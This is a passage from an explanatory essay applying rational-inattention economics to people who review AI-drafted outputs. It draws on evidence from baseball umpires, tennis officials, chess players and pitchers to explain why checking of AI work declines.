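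The versions make different predictions when the stakes or the AI's error rate change. Suppose one reviewer has a fixed capacity of 0.246 nats per draft, while another can use any amount of attention but loses 0.5 in payoff per nat. At q = 0.3 with K = F = 1, both catch 70% of faults. If K and F both double, the flexible reviewer uses more attention and catches 96%, while the fixed-capacity reviewer has no more to use and still catches 70%. If K and F stay at 1 and the AI's error rate falls to 15%, the flexible reviewer catches 24%, while the fixed-capacity reviewer still has 0.246 nats per draft and catches 75%.

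So the prediction that people check a reliable AI less depends on their having a better use for their attention, which most reviewers do. *Random Discrete Adjustment*, a set of notes from 2017, interprets the cost of a unit of information, λ, as the value of a manager's attention for other tasks. On this view, λ is high for a physician with a full waiting room and lower on a quiet afternoon. But the model predicts as much checking for the hundredth draft of the day as for the first, unless q, K, F or λ has changed in between.

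Organisations face capacity limits as well. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) proposes that proper review requires V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L the time needed to review each one and C the reviewers' total time. A clinic with an hour to review 100 drafts that need three minutes each has a fifth of the time it needs. It can review 20 drafts properly or spend 36 seconds on each of the 100. Naito expects missed errors to rise in either case and points to patent offices, where examiners with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents. But his inequality is an uncalibrated hypothesis, and for patient messages the review time per draft would vary widely.

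*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models the first of the clinic's options. In the model, reviewers of scientific papers properly verify a share of claims equal to capacity divided by demand, capped at 100%, and judge the rest by surface signals such as polish. In the clinic, reviewers would properly check 20 drafts and judge the other 80 by fluency, which is a poor guide to whether a language model's draft is correct. The clinic's average hit rate could fall steeply even if reviewers checked those 20 drafts as carefully as ever.

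### The reviewer's costs and the organisation's

Missed faults described as "optimal" are optimal for whoever bears K, F and λ. A reviewer bears the full effort of checking but usually only part of the harm from a mistake. Suppose that 10% of drafts are faulty, and that the reviewer loses 1 from each missed fault while the organisation loses 3. With F = 1 and λ = 0.5 as before, the reviewer approves everything unread, and the organisation loses 30 for every 100 drafts.

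If the reviewer bore the whole cost of 3, the threshold would fall to 0.2% and the hit rate would be 98%. Attention would then cost about 13 per 100 drafts and the remaining mistakes about 2, for a total of 15, which is half of what the organisation loses when nobody checks. Both reviewers behave rationally, and their results differ because they face different costs.

As the AI improves, it gets harder to make the reviewer bear those costs. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of their research, written with the help of generative AI, reports that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rare.

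To see why, suppose that a proper check takes $1 worth of effort and catches 80% of faults. The organisation can't see whether the reviewer has checked a draft, so it pays a bonus for each released draft that later proves free of faults. Skipping the check affects whether the reviewer gets the bonus only if the draft is faulty and the check would have caught the fault. This has probability 0.8q, where q is the share of drafts in which the AI errs. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus therefore has to be at least 1/(0.8q) dollars, which is $12.50 when the AI errs in 10% of drafts, $125 at 1% and $1,250 at 0.1%. The organisation pays this bonus nearly every time if the system is good, because nearly every draft is sound.

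The organisation could recover some of this by lowering basic pay, but not below zero. It could also avoid the problem if it could observe checking directly and pay for that. But a log showing that the physician opened the patient's record doesn't show that she compared it with the draft.

According to Wharton, a firm in this position may rationally delay adopting a better AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Bastani and Cachon favour systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so people know where to look for errors. The two piles of drafts above illustrate how much that can help. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruiters, also starts from a formal model in which people have less reason to stay attentive as the AI gets better.

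### Models with time and delegation

Nats are convenient for theory, but nobody can read them off a clock. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models the minutes spent checking. If a draft contains a fault, the time needed to find it varies randomly around an average of κ minutes, so a check of V minutes finds it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ). Repairing a fault costs R minutes, and a fault that gets through costs c minutes later on, often for someone else. The reviewer keeps checking until another minute saves less than a minute of expected trouble. That happens when the chance that the draft is faulty and the fault still unfound has fallen to

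q† = κ/(c − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is about 0.85%. If the AI's error rate q is below that, checking isn't worth the time. Above it, the best checking time is κ ln(q/q†), which is about 12 minutes at an error rate of 10% and 4 minutes at 2%. Faults get through in 0.85% of drafts in both cases. As in the table, a better AI saves checking time but doesn't reduce the faults that get through until its error rate falls below q† and checking stops. If the reviewer instead stops at the first fault found, slightly more faults get through as the AI improves, from 0.60% at an error rate of 30% to 0.84% at 2%.

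The two models differ on how much the stakes matter. Doubling c roughly halves Lijo's threshold, whereas doubling K cuts the entropy model's threshold to less than a seventh. The entropy model may exaggerate how readily people check high-stakes drafts from a reliable AI, because in that model a tiny effort yields a tiny amount of information. A real check often takes some minimum effort, such as opening the patient's record and finding the right page. Lijo's formula also lacks this minimum, but its threshold falls more slowly as the stakes rise.

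Lijo also works out what happens when reviewers misjudge the AI's error rate. If they believe that the AI errs ten times less often than it does, and the true rate is well above the threshold, they let through ten times as many faults. They save about 12 minutes per draft on checking but lose more than that to the extra faults, for a net loss of about 34 minutes. Believing that the AI errs ten times more often than it does wastes only about 7 minutes. Justified trust also takes work to establish, since reviewers would have to check 352 drafts and find no faults before they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%.

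Lijo tested some of these predictions with an AI model as the reviewer. It could check nine figures in each financial brief, which another AI had supposedly drafted. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours lost, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When truthfully told the error rate, the reviewer checked nothing in three cases out of four at 2% and always checked everything at 10% and above. When 30% of briefs contained an error but the instructions put the rate at 3%, wrong figures survived in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. The reviewer was calculating from times it had been given, and Lijo says the experiment provides no direct evidence about people.

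Workers often decide whether to use the AI as well as how carefully to check it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models both choices. A worker either does a task by hand or gives it to the AI. A worker who delegates chooses how hard to check the result and redoes the task if the check reveals an error. The worker's expected payoff is linear in the probability of delegating, so it is best to delegate either always or never. A small difference in ability can therefore switch a worker abruptly between the two.

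Huang and colleagues' illustrative parameter values show how this can hurt an institution. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI 65% of the time. If manual effort reduces the worker's payoff by 2.5 units, doing the task by hand gives the worker a payoff of 2.0 and the institution 6.75. If this worker is also so poor at spotting errors that checking isn't worthwhile, delegating without checking raises the worker's payoff to 3.1 and lowers the institution's to 4.9. A colleague who is much better at spotting errors also delegates but checks the results, which raises the institution's payoff to about 8.5. Huang and colleagues call the first worker's choice rational over-delegation, because it requires no bias or mistaken belief about the AI.

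### More than one kind of fault

A draft can be wrong in several ways, and this changes how AI advice affects checking. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies people who receive AI advice and then decide what else to find out. It judges the advice by the quality of the final decision and leaves out the person's effort, which an outside observer often can't see.

When there are only two possibilities, such as faulty and sound, advice never lowers the average quality of decisions, even though people may check less after receiving it, but with three or more possibilities it can. In one example, treatment is mildly helpful, very helpful or harmful, depending on the patient's condition. Without advice, the doctor would investigate before deciding. Advice can make one option look good enough that she stops investigating, and the tests she skips might have improved her decision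 more than the advice did. With four possibilities, advice can also draw attention away from the distinctions that matter most.

A tool that checks the facts in AI-written letters could have a similar effect. The physician may take a "facts checked" label as a reason to send the letter and not notice that the letter leaves out an urgent warning. The result shows that a label with correct information does not necessarily help, but not that such labels usually do harm.

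Faults also differ in how hard they are to find, which the standard model ignores. Walker-Jones (2019), in *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance*, illustrates this with a screen of 100 red and blue balls. A person can accept or reject a bet that pays out if most balls are blue and loses money if most are red. With the entropy cost, the model predicts that people are as likely to accept with 49 red balls as with 40, because the payoffs are the same in both cases. But a narrow majority is harder to see, and Walker-Jones cites experiments in which people did respond to the exact number.

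The model predicts that reviewers catch subtle and obvious faults equally often if missing either does equal harm. The experts in *EduPanel* caught larger planted errors more often than smaller ones. That gap could be consistent with the model if the larger errors mattered more, but difficulty is at least as plausible a reason. Walker-Jones proposes a measure of effort in which some distinctions are harder to make than others. Under that measure, a reviewer might rationally check for obvious faults and leave the subtle ones alone, and the overall hit rate would depend heavily on the mix of obvious and subtle faults.

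### What the reviewer can choose and know

The standard model lets people investigate however they like. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) objects that users of AI choose from a limited set of options. A radiologist can decide whether to consult a tool and how far to rely on it, but can't redesign its interface. Someone reviewing letters may realistically be able only to skim the draft or compare it with the record. With so few options, a reviewer may do worse than the 70% in the worked example, and a small change in q could cause an abrupt switch between skimming and comparing instead of the gradual decline in the table.

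The worked example also assumes that the reviewer knows the AI's error rate, which is rarely true. Reviewers have to learn it from the faults they find, and they find few if they rarely look. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which is about workers who misjudge what an AI can do, cites an analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which supervisors may never learn whether a machine is better than they are, partly because they explore too little. In the example, a reviewer who believes q is 10% approves every draft unread. If the true rate is 30%, or rises to 30% after a software update, the reviewer can't discover this from their own work and can remain mistaken until someone else complains.

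## When does the model predict a decline over a session?

A reviewer who has limited attention but plans ahead has no reason to run short of it before a long session ends.

### Why attention should stay level

Suppose a reviewer has a fixed amount of attention, A, for T drafts that are equally important and equally likely to be faulty. Let a_t be the attention given to draft t, and v(a_t) the benefit of giving it. The reviewer wants to maximise

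v(a₁) + v(a₂) + … + v(a_T), subject to a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T ≤ A

Assume v is concave, so each extra minute on a draft helps less than the minute before. If one draft gets more time than another, moving a minute from the first to the second raises the total benefit. The best plan therefore makes v′(a_t), the benefit of one more minute, equal for every draft. Since the drafts are identical, each gets A/T.

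For example, suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes for 20 drafts and finds a fault within *a* minutes with probability 1 − e^(−*a*/3). Spending three minutes on each draft catches 63% of the faults. Spending four minutes on each of the first ten and two on each of the rest catches 74% in the first half and 49% in the second, for an average of 61%. The declining plan is only two percentage points worse, so a reviewer could slip into a steep decline without much change in the overall result.

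The argument fails if a brief look is useless. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) discusses an exception to concavity, the Radner–Stiglitz nonconcavity, in which a small amount of information has no value because it would never change the decision. Suppose the reviewer in the example needs two minutes to open the patient's record before any checking can start. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each of the 20 drafts now catches only 28% of faults, while one who spends five minutes on each of 12 drafts catches 38%, even though the other eight go out unread. It doesn't matter which 12 are read, but a reviewer who works down the list until time runs out will miss the last eight, and the session's results will look as if attention had collapsed.

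A reviewer should also divide attention unevenly if the drafts differ. *Optimal allocation of attentional resource to multiple items with unequal relevance* (de Silva and Ma, 2018) studies how to divide a fixed budget among items when some are more likely to matter. Dividing it in proportion to those probabilities is generally not the best plan, and with a small budget it can be best to ignore some items that might matter. This gives a reason to expect a decline over a session if the risky drafts come first, but not if the order is random.

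Attention that stays level over a session can still vary from moment to moment. *Attention when you need* (Matthew, Boominathan and colleagues, 2025) models someone trying to detect a signal when attention takes effort. Depending on how much effort it takes, the best strategy is either to increase attention as evidence of the signal accumulates or to attend in rhythmic bursts. The bursts should come more often when signals are frequent, brief or well rewarded. Some lapses may therefore be part of a good strategy, but neither pattern is a steady decline.

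### When one draft is informative about the next

*Rational Inattention Dynamics* (Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, 2017) extends rational inattention to a series of decisions. In each period, a person chooses what to find out and then acts, with the same kind of penalty for attention as in the one-off model.

Their simplest example has two periods and two possible states, which we can think of as a sound draft and a faulty one. Each state is equally likely at first, and both λ and the value of a correct decision are 1. If the second state is independent of the first, the person solves the same problem twice and is right 73% of the time in both periods. But if the state has only a 10% chance of changing, the person is right 86% of the time in the first period and 79% in the second. The person acquires more information in the first period because it is useful in both. When the chance of a change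 is below about 16%, the person acquires no information in the second period and repeats the first decision.

A reviewer might do the same with several letters based on one patient's record. If the AI has read the record correctly for the first letter, it has probably done so for the second. The reviewer then checks less as the batch goes on, but starts by checking more than they would with unrelated letters, and is more accurate throughout.

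Steiner and colleagues also show that free feedback can reduce accuracy when states persist. If people expect to learn the current state after acting, the information they gather beforehand is less useful for later decisions, so they gather less. This needn't conflict with the laboratory finding that feedback improves detection, since feedback in the laboratory may also teach people what a target looks like, whereas in the model they already know.

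### When attention gets dearer

The depletion and boredom theories both suggest that attention takes more effort as a session goes on. The model represents this as a rise in λ, the effort required per unit of information. In the earlier example, 30% of drafts are faulty, a missed fault and a false alarm each carry a loss of 1, and λ starts at 0.5. If λ rises to 0.7, the hit rate falls from about 70% to 47%, and missed faults rise from 9 to 16 per 100 drafts.

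The false-alarm rate rises from 4.0% to 4.8% because the reviewer needs less evidence to approve or reject a draft. At first she rejects a draft when the chance of a fault reaches 88%, and later when it reaches 81%. She rejects fewer drafts, but a larger share of them are wrongly rejected. If λ keeps rising, the drop in rejections eventually outweighs the larger share of errors, and the false-alarm rate falls to 2.6% at λ = 1. Above about λ = 1.18, the reviewer approves everything unread.

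This decline depends on the reviewer responding only to how much effort attention takes at the moment. Suppose that each unit of attention makes the next one more effortful, and that the reviewer doesn't recover during the session. The total effort then depends on how many units she uses, not on which drafts get them. Using less attention early makes later attention easier by exactly enough to cancel any advantage of front-loading, so a reviewer who foresaw this would spread her attention evenly. For a far-sighted reviewer to plan a decline, attention must become more effortful as time passes whether or not she uses it, or she must recover during the session.

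Dragone (2009), in *I am getting tired*, models recovery. A worker has a reserve that effort drains and that refills by itself. In an earlier version, which sets out the mathematics, the reserve s changes at the rate

s(s̄ − s) − f(x)

where s̄ is its level after a long holiday and f(x) is the drain from effort x. It refills slowly when nearly empty or nearly full, and fastest in between. The best plan is to work hard when rested and less hard when tired, and to approach a level of effort that the worker can keep up indefinitely. A rested worker's effort therefore declines and then levels off, much like the laboratory curves, while a tired worker's effort rises.

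In the model, a worker whose reserve is very low does best to stop completely until the reserve has partly refilled. Dragone finds that noise, stress or several simultaneous tasks lower the best level of effort and can make breaks worthwhile. If workers also value being rested for its own sake, there can be more than one long-run outcome, and an enforced break can move a worker from a worse one to a better one.

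In Dragone's model, however, the worker keeps working indefinitely. When a session has a known end, attention left over has little value, so effort should increase over the last few drafts unless the reviewer needs that attention for something else afterwards.

### When the reviewer learns that the AI is reliable

Greater trust in the AI also reduces checking. With λ still at 0.5, when the reviewer's estimate of the error rate falls from 30% to 15%, the hit rate drops to about 24% and the false-alarm rate to 0.6%, as in the earlier table. If that estimate is wrong and 30% of drafts still contain errors, the reviewer misses the errors in about 23 of every 100 drafts.

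This effect doesn't depend on measuring attention by entropy. Che and Mierendorff (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention*, study someone who can keep looking for evidence or stop and act, with a penalty for each moment of delay. Someone who is nearly certain acts at once, while someone a little less certain looks for evidence against the favoured view, becomes more confident when none turns up, and soon stops. A reviewer who looks for a mistake, finds none and presses "approve" is doing much the same.

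But learning doesn't always move reviewers' estimates of the error rate in the same direction. If reviewers start with an accurate estimate and update it correctly, some will see few errors by chance and become more trusting, while others will see many and become more suspicious, so the average estimate won't change. Estimates fall overall only if reviewers start out too suspicious, as Craig thought people did in vigilance tasks, or learn incorrectly.

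A reviewer can underestimate the AI's error rate if she counts only the faults she catches. Suppose the AI errs in 30% of drafts throughout, and after each large batch she takes the share she just rejected as its error rate. She rejects 24% of the first batch. Her hit rate then falls to 58% in the second batch, where she rejects 19%, and to 43% in the third, where she rejects 14%. In the fourth she catches only 16% of the faults and rejects 5% of drafts. Because 5% is below the 11.9% threshold for approving drafts unread, she stops checking, even though the AI still errs in 30% of them.

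*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a population of learners. Each learner forms a belief about how often the AI is right, then solves a task alone, accepts the AI's answer, or makes the extra effort to verify it. Overreliance grows as learners stop verifying the AI's answers and just accept them.

Evidence of failure should reverse this kind of decline. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, remembered an AI citing an article that didn't exist. The participant said the failure "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify things. The learning explanation predicts this response, but a surprise could also interrupt boredom, as the telephone call did in Mackworth's experiment.

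### What false alarms can show

False alarms can also help distinguish a reviewer for whom attention takes more effort from one who trusts the AI more. The table compares the two reviewers at equal hit rates. The AI's true error rate is 30% in every row.

| Reviewer | λ | Believed error rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 30% | 70% | 4.0% | 2.3 | 0.6 |
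| Dearer attention | 0.70 | 30% | 47% | 4.8% | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| More trust | 0.50 | 20% | 47% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Much dearer attention | 0.92 | 30% | 24% | 3.5% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Much more trust | 0.50 | 15% | 24% | 0.6% | 1.8 | 1.6 |

When the hit rate has fallen to 47%, a reviewer who finds attention more effortful (a higher λ) makes three times as many false alarms as one who trusts the AI more, and about six times as many when it has fallen to 24%. A steep fall in false alarms therefore suggests greater trust, while a roughly constant number suggests that attention has become more effortful. In laboratory studies, hits and false alarms usually fell together, which fits a change in expectations better than a rise in λ.

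The test has limits. A reviewer who approves about a third of drafts unread and checks the rest as before would also have a hit rate of 47%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, which is between the rates the two explanations predict. Many reviewers probably become both more tired and more trusting. The test also needs large samples because false alarms are rare. With 5% significance and 80% power, a study needs about 740 sound drafts in each half of the session to detect a fall in the false-alarm rate from 4.0% to 1.6%, and over 10,000 to detect a rise from 4.0% to 4.8%.

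Measures of effort are less useful for this purpose. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that approvals of AI-written code rose while reviewers wrote 28% fewer comments. It favours habituation over well-founded trust and workload as the explanation, arguing that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. Under rational inattention, however, they would inspect less, and the paper allows that some of the reduction may be rational. Fewer comments are compatible with all three explanations, and distinguishing them much better would require counts of missed faults and false alarms.

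### When the reviewer spends too much too soon

Keeping attention level over a session requires planning, and people may not plan far enough ahead. *Costly Information Acquisition* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2006) proposes that people choose each search as if it were their last. In one of the paper's games, a player could take a sure $1 or pay $1 to inspect either of two risky projects. One had a 9% chance of paying $21 and the other a 76% chance of paying $10. The best first move is to inspect the 9% project, because if it fails, the player can still inspect the other. A short-sighted player starts with the 76% project. Over five games of this kind, 63% of first moves were short-sighted and 34% were optimal.

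The game tests whether people plan a sequence of searches, and it doesn't show that they use up their attention too early in a session. But suppose the reviewer with 60 minutes for 20 drafts is short-sighted and never plans for more than the next ten. She gives the first draft six minutes, a tenth of her time, and each later draft a tenth of what is left, until ten drafts remain and she divides the last 21 minutes equally among them. Her hit rate falls from 86% on the first draft to 50% on the eleventh and then stays there. Her average is about 60%, compared with 63% for the best plan. So a modest failure of planning can produce a steep decline that levels off, even if the reviewer never gets tired.

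In this example the budget is time, but in other models it is a stock of attention that decisions use up and rest restores. *The Dynamics of Inattention in the (Baseball) Field* (Archsmith, Heyes and colleagues, 2021) derives predictions from such models and tests them on baseball umpires. Important decisions should leave less attention for later ones, and a break should cancel that effect. People who look ahead should also save attention when they expect important decisions later. Short-sighted people would not, so changing what reviewers know about the rest of the session would help distinguish the two.

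### When a queue builds up

A reviewer's time can also become more valuable because work is piling up. In *Queue & AI*, the reviewer glances at each draft and uses clues such as vague citations or missing calculations to estimate π, the chance that it contains an error. Checking for t hours reduces that chance to πe^(−ηt), where η measures how effective the checking is. An error that escapes costs K, and each hour of review costs θ in delay to the rest of the queue. The reviewer chooses t to minimise

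θt + Kπe^(−ηt)

It is worth checking a draft only if

π > θ/(ηK)

The threshold rises with congestion and falls when escaped errors do more harm or checking is more effective. When a draft's risk is above the threshold, the best checking time is (1/η) ln(ηKπ/θ), which brings the remaining risk down to the threshold.

The penalty for delay, θ, depends in turn on how much the reviewer checks, because slow checking lengthens the queue. The model therefore solves for a θ consistent with the checking it produces. In a worked case with η = 2 and K = 2, θ is 0.426 and the threshold is 10.6%. When risky drafts become more common, θ rises to 1.316 and the threshold to 32.9%, even though drafts arrive no faster. The reviewer then checks each risky draft less. A draft with a 30% risk gets about half an hour of checking in the first case and none in the second. For a draft with a 50% risk, the chance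 of catching an error falls from 79% to 34%.

This model describes a queue in a steady state rather than a session from start to finish. Whether it implies a decline depends on how messages arrive. If they come in faster than the physician can clear them, each minute of checking delays more and more messages, so she should check less. But if she starts with 20 messages and no more arrive, a minute spent on the first delays 19 others, and that number falls to zero by the last, so she should check more carefully as she goes on. If messages keep arriving while she takes a break, she returns to a longer queue and should check less than before, whereas a reviewer who was tired should check more after resting.

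False alarms do little to distinguish congestion from fatigue. *Queue & AI* leaves them out, and in the entropy model a higher value of time has the same effect as a higher λ. Queue length and the response to breaks are better evidence.

### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that drafts come in random order. "Tiring" means that attention gets dearer with use and recovers with rest.

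| | After a break | Higher stakes | False alarms as hits fall | More work expected later | Last items of a session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level plan, fixed budget | No change | More care for important items, less for the others | No fall in hits, so no change | Less care for every item from the start | Same as the rest |
| Tiring | Hits recover | More care now, less afterwards | Roughly constant, falling only when checking nearly stops | Less care now if the reviewer looks ahead | Worst if the reviewer doesn't look ahead; better if she has saved some attention |
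| Learning that the AI is reliable | No change | More care now, no effect afterwards | Fall steeply | Little change, perhaps more early checking to learn about the AI | Low, unless a visible fault has restored suspicion |
| Short-sighted spending | Hits recover only if the break restores the budget | More care now, less afterwards | Roughly constant, as with tiring | No change until the work is close | Low |
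| Growing queue | Hits fall further if work keeps arriving | More care now, longer delays for the rest | Roughly constant, as with tiring | Less care now if the new work will join the queue | Better once nothing is waiting |

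## Do people spend attention as the model predicts?

Economists have tested these predictions on baseball umpires, chess players and volunteers judging coloured balls on a screen. People attend more closely when more is at stake, and some save attention for later. But volunteers in the laboratory respond to stakes far less sharply than the entropy formula implies.

### Umpires and important calls

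In baseball, an umpire behind home plate judges each pitch that the batter doesn't swing at. The pitch is a strike if any part of it passed through an imaginary box called the strike zone, and a ball if it didn't. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. Archsmith and colleagues compared over 3 million of these calls with the readings of a camera tracking system. The calls came from 127 umpires in 26,523 major-league games between 2008 and 2018. Umpires were right 84% of the time, which means around 19 mistakes in the about 120 calls they make in a three-hour game.

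Archsmith and colleagues measured how much each call mattered by simulating 5 million games and estimating each team's chance of winning from every situation. A call's "leverage" is the difference between the home team's chance of winning after a strike call and after a ball call. The average leverage is only 1.4 percentage points, and 99% of calls are at 8 points or less.

The study also measures what came before each call and what probably lies ahead. Past leverage is the sum for all earlier pitches in the same half-inning, which is one team's turn to bat and ends when three batters are out. Expected future leverage is the average sum for the rest of the half-inning in the simulated games. The regression is then

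P(correct call) = β₁ × current leverage + β₂ × past leverage + β₃ × expected future leverage + game effect + inning effect

The game effect limits the comparison to calls within the same game, which removes differences between umpires, teams, stadiums and dates. The estimates cover the second to ninth innings. The inning effect controls for elapsed time by giving each inning its own average accuracy, which separates the effects of leverage from any general tiredness as the game goes on.

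| Leverage | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Effect of one standard deviation on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.382 | 0.016 | +0.61 percentage points |
| Past | −0.033 | 0.126 | −0.41 percentage points |
| Expected future | −0.036 | 0.138 | −0.49 percentage points |

Each figure in the last column is the published coefficient multiplied by the published standard deviation. The paper's introduction gives the effects as 0.61%, 0.32% and 0.49%, which seem to be percentage points. Its figure for past leverage is slightly lower than the table's.

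Umpires are more accurate when a call matters more. They are less accurate when the half-inning has already contained important calls, or when important calls are likely to follow. Models of an attention budget predict this pattern for people who look ahead.

The effects are small, though. A one-standard-deviation increase in past leverage adds one mistake every two or three games. Archsmith and colleagues compare this to a drop from the median umpire to the 45th percentile, and the accuracy gain from current leverage to a rise to the 73rd. The rise looks large mainly because major-league umpires differ so little in accuracy.

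Important calls also tend to cluster. In a regression that leaves out past and future leverage, the coefficient on current leverage is only 0.15, so in practice umpires are about a quarter of a percentage point more accurate when leverage is one standard deviation higher.

The result also depends on the simulation. When the researchers calculated leverage from the records of real games, the coefficient on current leverage was close to zero in the full sample. They attribute this to noise, since a typical situation occurs only about 30 times in the records. Among situations that occurred at least 2,500 times, the coefficient rose to 0.15, compared with 0.45 for the same calls when leverage was simulated.

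### Does accuracy fall during a game?

Umpires get about two minutes' rest between half-innings. Important calls before the break had no detectable effect on accuracy after it. At the upper end of the 95% interval, the carry-over is about an eighth of the effect within a half-inning. This fits a stock of attention that refills quickly. But every half-inning ends with both a rest and a change of teams, so the study can't separate the effect of the rest from that of the interruption.

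The inning effects are a better guide to time on task. With leverage held constant, accuracy in the third to eighth innings stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of the second, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In the ninth, accuracy was 0.39 points lower than in the second. If a two-minute break fully restored attention, accuracy should be the same in both innings, so umpires may tire slowly in a way that short breaks don't fix. But ninth innings also differ in other ways. Fresh pitchers with different styles often come on late in a game, and the home team doesn't bat in the ninth if it is already ahead.

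Umpires also responded least to current leverage in the ninth inning, about 30% as much as in the third. Archsmith and colleagues suggest that tired umpires find it harder to refocus for an important call. Alternatively, leverage may vary much more in the ninth, and beyond a certain level, extra importance may make little difference to an umpire who is already concentrating.

The estimates imply that accuracy declines almost not at all within an ordinary half-inning. As play goes on, future leverage becomes past leverage, and because the two coefficients are nearly equal, the effects cancel out. An umpire who spread a fixed budget of attention sensibly over the half-inning would show the same pattern. Accuracy should fall only if the half-inning turns out to be longer or more important than the umpire expected.

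Umpires make only about seven calls between breaks, and cameras check every call, so their situation is very different from that of a physician reviewing her hundredth draft without a pause. The study is good evidence that people can ration attention over several minutes, but it provides little evidence about how they review for an hour without a break.

### Does a correct call mean an attentive umpire?

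Archsmith and colleagues infer attention from accuracy, assuming that a more attentive umpire is more likely to be right, all else being equal. The assumption is reasonable, but the other factors that affect accuracy are hard to hold constant.

Umpires could appear more attentive at important moments because batters have left them easier calls. Umpires make nearly all their mistakes on pitches near the edge of the strike zone. A batter with two strikes tends to swing at anything close, because he is out if he lets a strike go by. The pitches left for the umpire to call are then easier, often at a moment when the call matters a lot. Controls for the speed, spin, release point and type of pitch barely changed the estimates, but the paper's list of controls doesn't include distance from the edge of the zone.

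Past leverage grows with every pitch, and the regression doesn't separately control for the number of pitches since the last break. The estimate therefore combines the effect of how important earlier calls were with the effect of how many there were. Some of the apparent depletion could be an ordinary effect of time on task, which would still matter to reviewers but wouldn't show that important decisions are especially tiring.

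Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake, balls called as strikes and strikes called as balls. The count of balls and strikes helps determine leverage, so an umpire who hesitates to call a third strike could become more or less accurate at important moments without any change in attention. Separate figures for the two mistakes would help distinguish a change in how readily the umpire calls strikes from a change in attention.

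Results for individual umpires offer some support for an attention budget. Nearly all the 113 umpires with enough games showed effects in the same direction as the overall results. Those who responded most to current leverage also tended to lose the most accuracy when past or future leverage was high, with correlations of −0.40 and −0.49 respectively. But if current leverage tends to be high when past or future leverage is, a regression that overestimates one effect by chance will tend to underestimate the others, which could produce part of these correlations.

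The version published in 2025 reaches the same main conclusions. It covers 26,356 games and allows for some umpires' idiosyncratic strike zones, according to *Get Your Head in the Game, Ump!*, a University of Maryland news release (Binder, 2025). In the paper's abstract, Archsmith and colleagues add ego depletion, the psychological theory that people's decisions get worse as they make more of them, as a possible explanation for the errors that follow important calls. Ego depletion doesn't explain why umpires would take less care before important calls, which is the stronger evidence that they plan ahead.

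Tennis officials illustrate how consequences can move a criterion. From 2006, players at some tournaments could challenge a line call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system, check it in public, so here a machine reviews people. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compares officials' initial calls in 109 men's singles matches without this review and 589 with it. Reversing a wrong "in" call usually just gives the point to the challenger. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players may dispute that decision too. With review, officials became more reluctant to call balls out. Among balls landing within 20 mm of the line, wrong "in" calls became 8.6 percentage points more common and wrong "out" calls 4.1 points less common. There was no clear evidence that officials judged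 the ball's position any better, as mistakes on all balls within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. However, tournaments did not adopt review at random, and among events with matches both before and after its introduction, the shift towards "in" was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant.

### Chess players and pitchers

The clock in online chess shows how much time a player has left, which makes planning easier to study. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2024) used millions of moves to compare the benefit of thinking longer about the current move with the loss from having less time for later ones. The two should be equal for a player who divides time well, and they were equal among highly skilled players. Less skilled players spent too long on their moves, much like the short-sighted reviewer who uses up her hour on the first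 few drafts. Players also departed further from the best plan when they had less time.

If reviewers are like chess players, those who are new to the work or short of time will pace themselves worst. But chess players get a clear result after every game, so they probably learn to manage their time better than reviewers who rarely hear about the faults they missed.

Bhattacharya and Howard (2020) tested the entropy version of the theory on baseball pitchers in *Rational Inattention in the Infield*. A pitcher chooses between a fastball and a slower pitch, and the batter tries to anticipate the choice. If both knew exactly what each situation called for, both kinds of pitch would do equally well on average in every situation, because pitchers would throw the better kind more often and batters would adapt. But one kind often did better. Pitchers threw more fastballs in situations that favoured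 fastballs, but not enough to remove the difference.

Inattention would explain this, and several other findings fit that explanation. The advantage of one kind of pitch over the other disappeared at important moments, when pitchers have the most reason to think. Averaged over all situations, the two kinds did about equally well, as they should if pitchers know the general odds and only neglect the details. Bhattacharya and Howard estimate that fully taking in the situation would require effort worth about $9,770 per pitch, and that pitchers put in about $234 worth. Both estimates are based on a win being worth $10 million.

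They also predicted that pitchers would respond more to the situation when attention took less effort. Nobody can measure that effort directly, so they used substitutes such as the pitcher's age, the temperature and the team's emphasis on data analysis. Age is a poor substitute because it affects a pitcher's arm as well as his thinking.

### How choices can contradict the theory

Researchers can test the model even though they can't see how much effort attention takes. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, derived conditions that people's choices must meet if any level of effort is to explain them. To apply these conditions, researchers need to know how often people choose each action in each state, such as how often reviewers reject faulty drafts and how often they reject sound ones.

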